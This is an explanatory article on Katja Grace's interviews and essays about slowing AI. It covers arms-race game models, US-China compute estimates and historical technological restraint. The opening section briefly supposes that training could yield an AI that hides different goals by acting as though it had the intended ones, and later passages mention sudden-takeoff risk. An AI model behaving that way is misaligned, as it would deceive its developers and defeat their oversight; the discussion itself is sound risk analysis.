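# Katja Grace's podcast interviews on slowing down AI and estimating its risk

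## The two interviews and the view that AI cannot be slowed

Katja Grace is a researcher who studies the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI). She co-founded AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, and is best known for her case for slowing AI development and for surveys that ask AI researchers when they expect machines to outdo human workers and how dangerous that might be. Many people who fear advanced AI have considered slowing it hopeless or likely to backfire. Grace disputed that view in a September 2022 interview with Michaël Trazzi on the podcast The Inside View, and then in an essay that December. She discussed the subject again, more briefly, in a March 2024 interview with Gus Docker on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The question is still debated. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers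 sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems.

Grace started AI Impacts in 2014 with Paul Christiano, who later moved to the Alignment Research Center. The group traces its origin to an experiment in ranking charitable causes by structured argument. In an earlier podcast interview, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), Grace described its work as partly research and partly organizing what people already know so that it is accessible. The big questions, such as whether AI is likely to destroy humanity's future, are too hard to attack directly, so the staff break them into smaller ones. Grace gave an example in June 2023 on Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. To judge whether AI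 will advance in sudden jumps, one can ask how often technologies in general have jumped, which leads to smaller questions such as whether Eli Whitney's cotton gin was much better than earlier gins.

The danger is human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and the fear is that someone will build a very capable system without achieving this. Grace gave Hear This Idea a three-step argument: very capable AI will probably have goals, meaning that it tries to bring about particular outcomes; those goals will probably be bad by human standards; and very capable agents pursuing bad goals are likely to do enormous harm. The goals could be bad because the makers captured human values slightly inaccurately and the small error mattered a great deal. Training could also produce a system with quite different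 goals that understands its situation well enough to act as though it had the intended ones. Grace does not consider any of this settled. She has published a long list of counterarguments, and she finds the step about bad goals the most doubtful, because systems that learn from many examples are often good at picking up subtle things that nobody could write down.

### Which interview is which

Trazzi posted his episode, "Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI, AI Expert Surveys, and Estimating AI Risk", on 16 September 2022. Docker's episode for FLI, "Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers", came out eighteen months later, on 14 March 2024.

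The confusion has a few likely causes. Both titles begin with the same words, and both conversations deal with surveys of AI researchers and with slowing down. FLI also has ties to Grace and to the subject. *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, an FLI profile (Kumar, 2016), lists $49,310 as the sum recommended for AI Impacts under a project grant. In 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the largest AI training runs, and Grace signed it. Someone who half remembers an interview with her about slowing AI could easily attribute it to FLI. The mistake matters for anyone quoting figures, because Trazzi asked about her 2022 survey and Docker asked about a later, larger one.

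Trazzi's interview opened with Grace's thoughts on a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander about slowing AI progress. She questioned whether AI developers are in an arms race. They then discussed her new survey and other ways of estimating the risk, including her own rough figure of 7% for the chance that AI destroys the world. In this last part she described two changes that she expects to arrive together. Each person has always had only one brain to think with, so the capacity for mental work has never been as unequally distributed as money can be. AI will add a vast new supply, and a large share of it could go to one person, one company or one narrow set of goals. At the same time, people will be making new agents, something like alien minds. Grace saw the gravest risk in the combination of the two changes, with most of the new mental work serving the new minds.

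Docker's interview has a different balance, with under five minutes of a conversation of more than an hour spent on slowing down AI and arms races. According to the show notes for the Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers* (2024), the first eighteen minutes are about the surveys. Opinions on slowing down AI come up at 29:35 and arms races at 31:25, and by 34:00 the topic is the risks that researchers agree about most. Much of the conversation is about sudden jumps in progress and what happens as AI passes human-level intelligence. Grace gave her fullest spoken treatment of slowing down to Hear This Idea, between these two interviews.

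### The case against slowing down

In August 2022, Alexander published "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that many people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI from becoming dangerous, believe that AI could end the world, that nobody yet knows how to align it, and that the best hope is delay. Environmentalists who thought this way about oil would be fighting the oil companies, but AI safety people go to parties with the staff of AI companies, and some of them founded the companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and former OpenAI safety researchers started Anthropic. Alexander asked why the field did not turn against the companies, either through social disapproval or by lobbying for rules heavy enough to stall the industry.

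One answer was that public shaming works best on companies whose staff already care about safety, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those three slowed down, the lead would pass to firms such as Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings about extinction irresponsible. Alexander described the choice as one between OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook reaching it in 2044. He said he had made up the dates, and allowed that a gap of thirty years might be long enough to transform alignment research. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much delay a campaign could cause, and he had no estimate of that.

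National regulation would bind careless firms as well as careful ones, and Alexander thought it might be achievable. Safety advocates could ally with privacy campaigners and organised labour, or they could offer the biggest companies rules that would shut out smaller rivals. But American law does not bind China, which he then added as the third competitor in his hypothetical race, with a date of 2048. He thought an agreement with China would be extremely hard to get. When he told AI policy specialists this, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

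The remaining argument was that safety advocates needed to stay on good terms with AI companies and researchers. The companies employed safety researchers, paid them well and gave them access to the newest models. The safety field also needed recruits, and most would have to be ordinary AI researchers, who were neutral or mildly sympathetic. A campaign against their work could lead them to see safety advocates much as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. It could also end quiet cooperation, such as one team's attempt to get the companies to agree on a common policy for publishing potentially dangerous results.

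Trazzi gave the relevant part of his interview the heading "Contra Scott Alexander on Slowing Down AI Progress". Alexander recommended the interview to his readers but doubted that Grace was really against him. In a passage preserved in the Astral Codex Ten archive entry *Michael Trazzi*, he explained that he had meant to survey different opinions, not to defend one side strongly. That fairly describes most of the post, which spends several paragraphs on ways regulation might work. It fits the part about friendship less well, because there he judged the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim". Grace mostly disputes widely circulated arguments that Alexander happened to have collected in one place.

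### What Grace proposed

Three months after the interview, Grace (2022) answered those arguments at length in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She had been arguing about the subject with people for many months, and she thanks Trazzi among others. The essay condenses Alexander's post into three objections (losing a race, the difficulty of worldwide coordination, and betraying friends in the companies) and adds others she had heard elsewhere. Some people told her that any delay would be too short to matter. Others said that regulators understand too little about advanced AI to regulate it well, or that fast progress now would be smoother and therefore safer.

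Grace's idea of "slowing down" AI includes a fall in funding that reduces the general pace of progress. It also includes a shift of people and money from work that leads more directly to danger into other projects, which might happen if very large models came to cause widespread concern. She also counts halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which for some systems could mean never building them. She acknowledged that people were already discussing parts of this under other names, but she saw no one openly considering active steps to slow AI now.

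Such a broad definition makes Grace's position easier to accept, but it also makes agreement less informative. Someone who wants dangerous experiments halted but opposes a general cut in AI funding still favours slowing down in her terms. The objections also apply more to some of the things she includes than to others. Alexander's worry about handing over the lead applies fully to a careful company that stops work alone, but much less to a rule that binds every company.

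Grace's thesis is modest. She wrote that she had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow some AI research, but that a first guess should be "a strong 'probably'" and that the idea deserved a good deal of thought before anyone dismissed it. In her conclusion, she said she could still go either way on near-term efforts. She was firmer in objecting to how people in AI safety judged the idea. They had spent about fifteen years trying to design a safe superintelligence, an absurdly ambitious project by most standards, and met its difficulties with enthusiasm, yet they dismissed slowing AI down because it would involve coordinating many people. Grace thought it far from obvious that this was much harder than designing a safe superintelligence.

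The policy specialists had put the same question to Alexander, and he had no answer to it. The argument shows only that people are inconsistent, and they could become consistent by losing hope in both projects. They could also reasonably treat the two differently because the consequences of failure differ. A failed alignment project mostly wastes its researchers' time, although some of what they learn may help to build more capable AI. A failed campaign against AI companies could weaken the careful ones and leave safety researchers without allies. If that is right, caution about slowing down AI need not come from timidity, and Grace has to show that a failed attempt would do less harm than people suppose.

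People who objected on grounds of friendship often described a push for slower progress as "defecting", a game theory term for breaking off cooperation to gain an advantage. Grace replied that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and that many of them think the risk is serious, so asking for caution is a way of cooperating with them. She also argued that they have no moral right to endanger everybody else. She conceded that the companies might well retaliate, but said the honest way to put this is "we might get punished", which is a prediction and not a moral judgment. She added that plenty of people outside the AI safety community have a stake in the outcome and could campaign without betraying anyone.

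I find the moral half of this reply convincing.

The practical half is weaker, because losing access to models and funding would hurt safety research regardless of who was right, and angry company staff might not distinguish the safety community from outside campaigners who repeat its arguments.

By the Hear This Idea interview in June 2023, Grace was thinking less about whether to slow down AI than about what exactly to slow. Delaying the start of training runs is different from delaying the release of finished systems. She thought a policy could make matters worse if it held back the visible consequences of AI while the underlying technology kept improving. One of the hosts suggested that safety advocates have a fixed stock of credibility and should save it for a more dangerous moment. Grace thought credibility worked more like a bet, in that advocates would gain more of it if events proved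 them right, and she expected AI to keep looking frightening. An early slowdown would also give people practice, and would be easier to arrange before particular people stood to make fortunes the following year.

Grace had signed the FLI letter by then. The criticism she discussed at most length was a version of Alexander's first argument, that a pause would let trailing companies catch up with the leaders and the race would be faster once the pause ended. She granted that no pause might be better than a six-month one if those were the only options. But she thought both outcomes were bad, that the aim should be a much longer pause, and that a short pause would make a long one more likely. She offered little evidence for that last political forecast beyond her sense that asking for what one wants shifts opinion further than asking for slightly more than people already accept.

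## Whether AI development is an arms race

People treat AI development as an arms race when they fear that a careful developer who slows down would only hand the lead to a careless one. In game theory, an arms race is a contest in which each side does better by building, whether or not the other builds, although both would be better off if neither did. Grace doubted this description of AI development when she spoke to Trazzi. In her December 2022 essay, she used three small games to show how much the description depends on the danger of what the players are building.

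### Three games

Each game has two players, who choose whether to build or hold back. In the arms race, each player has ten units of wealth, and building weapons costs one unit. A player who ends the round with more weapons takes everything the other has. The first number in each cell is Player 1's gain or loss, and the second is Player 2's.

| Arms race | Player 2 holds back | Player 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
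| Player 1 holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| Player 1 builds | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If Player 2 holds back, Player 1 gets 9 by building and nothing by holding back. If Player 2 builds, Player 1 loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. Building is better either way, and the same is true for Player 2, so both build and lose 1 each, though they would have lost nothing if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Grace treats a real arms race as many rounds of it.

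In the game Grace calls the suicide race, if either player builds anything, everything is destroyed. Both players lose their ten units, and a player who builds also loses the unit it spent.

| Suicide race | Player 2 holds back | Player 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| Player 1 builds | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

In this game, a player never does better by building, even if the other player is already building. A person who believes that advanced AI means near-certain death therefore gains nothing by racing, however many others race. Grace concedes that few people are that pessimistic, so in her last game, if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. Otherwise the arms race rules apply. The expected payoffs are halfway between those of the other two games.

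| 50% chance of doom | Player 2 holds back | Player 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| Player 1 builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now each player does best by copying the other. Building lowers a player's payoff from 0 to −1 if the other holds back, but raises it from −10 to −6 if the other builds. This is an assurance game, in which both holding back and both building are stable outcomes, and two players who trust each other can both hold back without sacrificing anything. Grace concluded that even in simple models, it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race.

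### How much danger it takes

Grace worked out only the 50% case, but she added that very low odds of doom would bring back the arms race and very high odds would bring back the suicide race. Her rules can be used to calculate the odds at which the game changes, though the arithmetic that follows is not in the essay. Let p be the chance of doom if anyone builds. A lone builder spends 1, gains 10 with probability 1 − p and loses 10 with probability p, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20p.

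| Chance of doom p | Player 2 holds back | Player 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 − 20p |
| Player 1 builds | 9 − 20p, −10 | −1 − 10p, −1 − 10p |

Building is the better choice against a player who holds back when 9 − 20p is above zero, which means p is below 0.45. It is the better choice against a player who builds when −1 − 10p is above −10, which means p is below 0.9. The game is therefore an arms race when p is below 0.45 and an assurance game when p is between 0.45 and 0.9. Above 0.9, building is never the better choice.

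In the middle range, the right choice depends on the probability q that the other player will build. At p = 0.5, the expected payoff is −1 − 5q for building and −10q for holding back, so building is better once q passes 20%. Even a player who is 75% sure the other will hold back should build. The threshold rises with the danger, to 50% at p = 0.6 and about 71% at p = 0.7. When the danger is only just high enough to make restraint stable, a little suspicion is enough to make a player build, so ways for each side to check on the other are very valuable.

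In 2022, Grace estimated the risk at 7%. At p = 0.07, the expected payoff is 7.6 for a lone builder and −1.7 for each of two builders, so building is the better choice whatever the other player does, and the simple game is an arms race.

She warned that all the payoffs were made up, and one is very odd, because extinction costs a player 10 units, exactly as much as losing to the rival. If extinction costs L units instead, a lone builder expects 9 − 10p − pL, which is negative once L exceeds (9 − 10p)/p. When p is 7%, that threshold is about 119 units, or 12 times the prize. Anyone who thinks extinction is more than 12 times as bad as victory is good would then do better not to build against a rival that holds back. I suspect most people think extinction is much worse than that, but most people are not making the decision. Grace (2023), in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, pointed out that whether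 Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to the public but a lot to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune.

However, treating extinction as a worse outcome does not deter a player whose rival is already building. In Grace's game a second builder does not add to the risk of extinction, so the expected loss from extinction is the same whether or not the player joins in, and joining in is the better choice at any p below 0.9. At a 7% risk, the game can therefore become an assurance game but never a suicide race.

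That feature of the game is hard to believe, since two hurried projects are probably more dangerous than one. If each carries an independent 7% risk, the total risk with two builders is about 13.5%. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does, provided extinction counts as a loss of more than about 127 units. An image in Grace's 2023 Time essay fits this version better than her tables do. A crowd stands on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person reasons that a sprint might break the ice, but that Bob may sprint anyway and would do it less carefully. Every extra runner adds to the strain on the ice. Grace writes that the game the players are in depends on, among other things, how much the danger rises when others speed up, how much safety a slower pace adds, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster.

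### The spreadsheet model

Friends of Grace's responded to the simple games by arguing that if there is any hope of surviving unaligned AI, and the other side will build it anyway, racing could be worth it just to have better people in charge of whatever future remains. Grace decided she needed to write the argument out, so she built a spreadsheet.

Its two players, Alice and Bob, each divide their effort between safety and capabilities, meaning work that makes systems more powerful. One of them will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI powerful enough to settle the future. Alice's chance of being first rises along an S-shaped curve as she puts more into capabilities relative to Bob. Each player's safety equals their own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. The winner's system leads to one of several futures, from utopia to extinction. One is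 "lock-in", in which the winner uses AI to fix a particular set of values permanently. In a second version, the players choose only a speed, and the amount of alignment is set in advance.

Grace picked an example that sounds like a case for racing. In it, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in something mediocre, worth 5% as much as utopia. Bob is slightly worse than Alice. If he locks something in, there is a 5% chance that it is actively bad. With an aligned system, Alice would reliably reach the best future, but Bob has a 5% chance of ending up with a mildly bad one. Bob puts everything into capabilities. Alice has a 50% chance of winning if she does the same and no chance if she puts everything into safety. Half of her safety work carries over to Bob.

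In the model, Alice does best by putting everything into safety. A calculation simpler than the spreadsheet shows why. It assumes that utopia is worth 1 and extinction 0, that an unaligned system that avoids both doom and lock-in still brings utopia, and that a half-safe project has a 50% chance of alignment. If Alice races, she and Bob each have a 50% chance of winning with an unsafe system. If she works only on safety, Bob certainly wins, with a 50% chance that his system is safe. Either way, there is a 50% chance that Bob wins with an unsafe system. Alice's choice changes only the other 50%, which is either an unsafe victory of her own, worth about 0.86, or a safe victory for Bob, worth about 0.95.

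At 7%, building is the better choice in the simple game but the worse one in the spreadsheet. Much of the difference comes from how bad it is to lose. The loser forfeits everything in the simple game, while in the spreadsheet Bob's victory is nearly as good as Alice's. On the assumptions above, Alice should race if she thinks a safe victory for Bob would be worth less than about 0.86, meaning that it would lose more than about 14% of the value of the future. Many Americans who fear a Chinese victory would put the loss higher than that. Grace called her models flawed in many ways and claimed only that the best speed is sensitive to many parameters within plausible ranges. That claim holds up, and it counts equally against confident advice to race or to go slowly.

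### Replies to the models

In the tables, both players have the same estimate of the danger, but real developers disagree about it. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 5% will build regardless. A rival who puts it at 50% and expects this does better by building too, losing 6 instead of 10. One confident developer can therefore pull cautious ones into a race they consider mad. Grace accepted that holding back may make no sense against an opponent who misunderstands the game and is racing anyway, and her remedy was to talk to the opponent.

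In June 2023 she made a bolder suggestion on Hear This Idea, which she called a wild proposal, that the United States could slow down a great deal on its own. China would see a rival give up something valuable, which is much better evidence of fear than a diplomat's assurance. One host wondered what would have happened if the United States had openly declined to build nuclear weapons. Grace thought the cases differed, because everyone knew what a nuclear weapon did, whereas the other side would learn something about the danger of AI from American restraint. I doubt the signal would be so clear. Chinese officials could attribute an American slowdown to domestic politics or suspect secret work, and the United States would have given up progress before it learned how they had interpreted it.

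A simpler objection is that the companies say they are racing and plainly are. Grace (2026) replied in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that competing hard does not change what the winner gains, just as playing chess hard wins nothing at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She compared AI developers to cities that drag wooden horses through their gates because their enemies are doing the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. She is right that the companies' behaviour does not show that racing is rational. But in an assurance game a player's best move depends on what the others do, so a rival's decision to build matters even if it is a mistake.

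Grace also discussed with friends whether it matters who wins. She suggested that any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal would have a similar chance of creating something good. Her friends answered that the other side might be more foolish or might lock in worse values. Alexander took something close to Grace's side in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argued that nobody won the electricity race or the car race in a way that changed the balance of power, and that a country two years behind in AI would normally just have slightly worse AI. He made an exception for a sudden takeoff, in which a system improves itself so fast that the first to reach some threshold wins everything. In that case nobody would have time to correct the system's goals, so alignment would matter far more than who got there first. If the system did stay aligned, he expected such abundance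 that any ruler who wasn't a sadist would let people enjoy it, and he thought this included Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg.

The first half of this is persuasive, but the second requires a lot of trust in people with unlimited power. Alexander argues that Xi put Uighurs in camps because he feared revolt, and that a ruler nobody could overthrow would have no reason to. He may be right, but rulers have been cruel for other reasons, and in the spreadsheet a modest difference between the two winners is enough to reverse the advice.

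Grace's friends also doubted that a rival would use Alice's safety research. By the same rough calculation, safety work remains the better choice in Grace's example even if only a tenth of it reaches Bob, because an unsafe victory for Bob is hardly worse than an unsafe victory for Alice. Bob's use of the research matters much more if his victory would be a disaster. In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace also said that safety research could make a rival more willing to build a system, since a rival who did not know how to align it might otherwise be too frightened to try.

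### Who is defecting

In the arms race table, "defect" means building AI. Grace's critics had used the word for nearly the opposite, a campaign to slow AI down. She quoted the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a push for regulation to fail and to leave AI researchers seeing safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Grace replied that urging caution is cooperative. She also argued that if anything here deserves to be called defection, it is building machines that could plausibly destroy the world, or standing by while others do.

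She also thought the word itself could do harm. Someone who described every evening with friends as cheating on their partner would soon hurt the partner, even if the evenings were innocent. Likewise, if safety advocates describe a request for caution as a betrayal, company researchers are more likely to see it as one. Grace allowed that the matter would be harder if developers were confident that their work was safe and she merely disagreed. But about half the researchers she had surveyed were more pessimistic than she was.

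### The United States and China since 2025

Most talk of an AI race is now about the United States and China. In Grace's tables, a player who holds back while the other builds loses everything. But a country with a long lead can slow down somewhat without losing it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published late in 2025, Alexander argued that the United States had such a lead, with a ten-to-one advantage in computing power. He estimated that the safety rules then under discussion, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and publishing safety policies, would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model and shrink the advantage to about 9.8 to one. He argued that chip exports mattered far more, citing a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times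 as much at the usual rate of smuggling. Allowing the sale of advanced chips to China could cut the advantage to about two to one. His figures do not cover a unilateral halt, and he noted that most people who want a pause want China to join it.

Rohit Krishnan agreed with much of this but rejected the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Krishnan argued that the direct cost of a rule is a poor guide to how much it slows an organisation. For example, Facebook's lawyers make up about 2.5% of its staff but slow the business by far more than that. Alexander had also relied on China's leaders not believing in superintelligence, but Krishnan thought they could quickly change their minds and redirect money. Rules do slow companies beyond their direct cost, but Krishnan did not estimate by how much for AI companies. The slowdown would have to be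 many times Alexander's figure to erase a ten-to-one lead.

Later estimates still show a wide gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres could run the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028. Comparing the two countries as a whole rather than single sites, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the ratio of American to Chinese computing capacity at nine to one and argued that the United States had a large enough lead to slow its most advanced work. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*,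 put the ratio at about seven to one but the American lead in models at only six to nine months. A long pause by the United States alone could erase a lead of that length, though safety rules would barely reduce it.

The two governments have also begun to talk, as Grace hoped they would. At a summit in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action, that American labs needed to keep their lead,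 and that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips that same week. A promise about how armies use AI doesn't limit how fast either country builds it, though regular contact could make a later agreement on development easier to trust.

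## What the history of restrained technologies shows

Grace turned to history for evidence of whether people ever hold back when they would all gain by it, which game theory alone can't show. She argued that the world pursues very few of the technologies open to it. Many people believe instead that someone will eventually build any technology that is possible and profitable, so resisting one is futile and extreme. Her December 2022 essay lists about ten valuable fields that she guessed had moved far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research.

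The essay gives most of these only a line or two. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, later studied three cases in detail, and Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. Restraint happened in all the cases below, but some are weaker precedents for AI than they first appear.

### Strep A vaccines

Grace's most striking example is that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Strep A is a bacterium that causes sore throats and, in some people, rheumatic fever, an immune reaction that can permanently damage the heart. Vaccine researchers often describe the episode as she does. *An Experimental Group A Streptococcus Vaccine That Reduces Pharyngitis and Tonsillitis*, for example, refers to a ban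 on research in humans that lasted two and a half decades.

The trouble began with a trial in Boston between 1965 and 1967. Benedict Massell and colleagues gave 21 healthy children weekly injections of a partly purified strep protein for 18 to 33 weeks. Two of them developed rheumatic fever, and a third probably did. *Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* (Asturias, Excler and colleagues, 2023) describes how weak this evidence was. Every child had a sibling who had had rheumatic fever, and there was no control group. Massell's team instead compared three cases of rheumatic fever among 18 strep throats in the vaccinated children with five among 447 in unvaccinated siblings from earlier years.

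In January 1979 the FDA prohibited strep A organisms and their derivatives in bacterial vaccines. The FDA's *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005) explains that the rule was aimed at old, poorly defined mixtures of bacteria, many of them sold as treatments for colds, asthma or arthritis. The agency's expert panel had said it was not condemning the purified vaccines then in trials. But developers thought the rule covered those too, and the FDA withdrew it partly for that reason. According to *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines*, 25 years passed without a reported trial. That gap ended in 2004, slightly before the rule was withdrawn, when the medical journal JAMA published a small American trial conducted under FDA oversight.

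"Banned" is therefore too strong, although the effect on research was close to what Grace described. A narrow rule and the memory of three sick children were enough to stop a field for a generation. The harm to people is harder to estimate. The lost years probably mattered. *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape* reports that in the 1970s, researchers deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to strep and found purified vaccines up to 89% effective. But Asturias and colleagues found only five modern trials, all small and early, with no serious safety problems. More than seventeen years after the FDA dropped the rule, nobody had run a large trial of whether such a vaccine works, so most of the deaths from strep A, now about 639,000 a year, would probably have happened even without the rule.

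### Nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials

Heninger's three cases involve much more money. Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease, so they can test the vaccine faster. The dates and costs below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

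| Technology | Who held it back | Means | Since | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Governments, under pressure from local and then national movements | Bans, cancelled plants, costly safety rules | 1964 (US), 1987 (Italy), 2011 (Germany) | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Geoengineering | Climate scientists and environmental groups | Opposition to experiments | 1974 | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
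| Challenge trials | Ethics boards and drug companies | Refusal to approve or propose trials | 1974 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives for covid-19 |

The cost estimates are guesses to the nearest power of ten. Korzekwa gives a higher figure for nuclear power in some countries, tens of billions of dollars a year, and gives only "many thousands" of lives for covid.

Korzekwa uses nuclear power to explain how restraint can reinforce itself. Until about 1970, each doubling of the number of plants made the next ones cheaper. Then regulation and public opposition cut the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn, and costs began to rise. He attributes a tenfold increase in American construction costs to safety oversight. In geoengineering, opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown that the method is safe, and nobody can show that without experiments.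 But the scientific taboo on geoengineering was fragile. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on cooling the planet this way in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

The main obstacle to challenge trials was the way people assign blame. They blame a regulator who approves a trial that goes wrong, but rarely one who blocks a good trial. Researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

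Korzekwa's biggest doubt about all three cases is whether any one person or company was tempted. Nuclear power's health benefits go to the public, and Pfizer would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. He couldn't tell whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. AI companies expect to keep far more of the value they create, so these cases are weak evidence about how people behave when they could make a fortune themselves.

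### Recombinant DNA and human gene editing

The closest precedent for AI researchers restraining themselves is recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments until they understood the dangers. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, though they kept a ban on the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the laboratories it funded, and it relaxed the rules in later years.

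For most recombinant DNA research, the halt around the 1975 Asilomar conference lasted only months and did little to set the field back. By 1978, Genentech had bacteria making human insulin. Asilomar is a good precedent for pausing a kind of work until there are safety rules for it, which is one of the things Grace means by slowing down, but a poor one for a long delay. The biologists also had an easier task than AI companies would, because few of them yet had a commercial stake in the outcome.

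Grace gave more weight to human cloning and gene editing, which countries barely pursue even though she thought they would make a country more competitive. She knew of no explicit agreement between countries. Some agreements do exist, including a 1998 Council of Europe protocol against cloning and a non-binding 2005 United Nations declaration, but many governments wrote their own laws. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the norm in 2018 by announcing the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

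Embryo editing is less tempting to countries than it looks, because any advantage would take decades to appear. He Jiankui's case also shows that this kind of restraint works by punishing the first offender, even though it doesn't stop him. That was enough to keep edited births very rare. Korzekwa pointed out that past technologies mostly did harm in proportion to how much people built, so two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, norms as strong as those on nuclear power would still be too weak.

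### Coordination without a treaty

Grace argued that large numbers of people often behave alike without any agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because it isn't in anyone's interest and everyone knows it. If advanced AI would probably kill its makers along with everyone else, spreading good information could achieve much of what a treaty would. People who call coordination on AI hopeless usually imagine a treaty that every country signs and every country wants to break.

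Stigma can work even on people who don't share the reasons for it. Grace observed that plenty of people find Victorian clothes more beautiful than modern ones, yet don't wear them in the street because it would be strange. A norm can also spread because people fear being punished for not punishing others, in which case a small group of believers may be enough to sustain it. Many governments can also adopt similar laws at once, because they have similar interests or copy each other. Grace saw evidence of this in quite different countries becoming cautious about the same technologies. Nuclear power is a partial exception, since France welcomed it but neighboring Italy voted against it.

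A commenter on the essay identified a serious flaw in the comparison with sand. Nobody gains by eating a little sand, but a slightly better AI system is usually useful and harmless. If AI becomes deadly above some level of ability, nobody knows where that level is, and each small step towards it looks worth taking. Even if 99 labs decide that the next step is too dangerous, the hundredth can take it. Shared self-interest could therefore stop a project that everyone recognises as suicidal, but AI developers are unlikely to face such a clear choice. Restraint would have to depend mostly on stigma and law, and Korzekwa saw difficulties there too. AI is already a large field in which many people have invested their careers, and an inspector may find it hard to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine.

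### How well the comparison holds

Grace and AI Impacts collected these examples because restraint had occurred. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The examples show that restraint can happen, but not how often it succeeds, because nobody counted the technologies that people tried and failed to restrain.

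Critics of the essay argued that people fear climate change and nuclear war more than they fear AI, yet countries kept producing fossil fuels and built thousands of nuclear warheads. The nuclear case is especially awkward for Grace, who cited non-proliferation as a success. Around four countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty, and the world held back reactors more effectively than bombs. One reply was that fossil fuels run through the whole economy and are expensive to replace, whereas genetically modified crops were new and governments could restrict them at little immediate cost. That favours acting early, because the argument for restraint weakens as more businesses come to depend on AI.

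Grace also cited penicillin as evidence that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is a good example of a valuable idea being neglected, but it has little bearing on AI, which has plenty of money and attention.

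Grace's later essay "We can prevent progress!" objects to both the claim that nobody can prevent progress and its use of the word "progress". People who make the claim use the word to mean new tools and knowledge, but it also implies that things are getting better, which is the point in dispute. Grace also asked what mechanism they had in mind. If funding, regulation and the price of inputs can speed up a technology, they can presumably slow it down, and slowing it a lot would usually be enough without stopping it completely.

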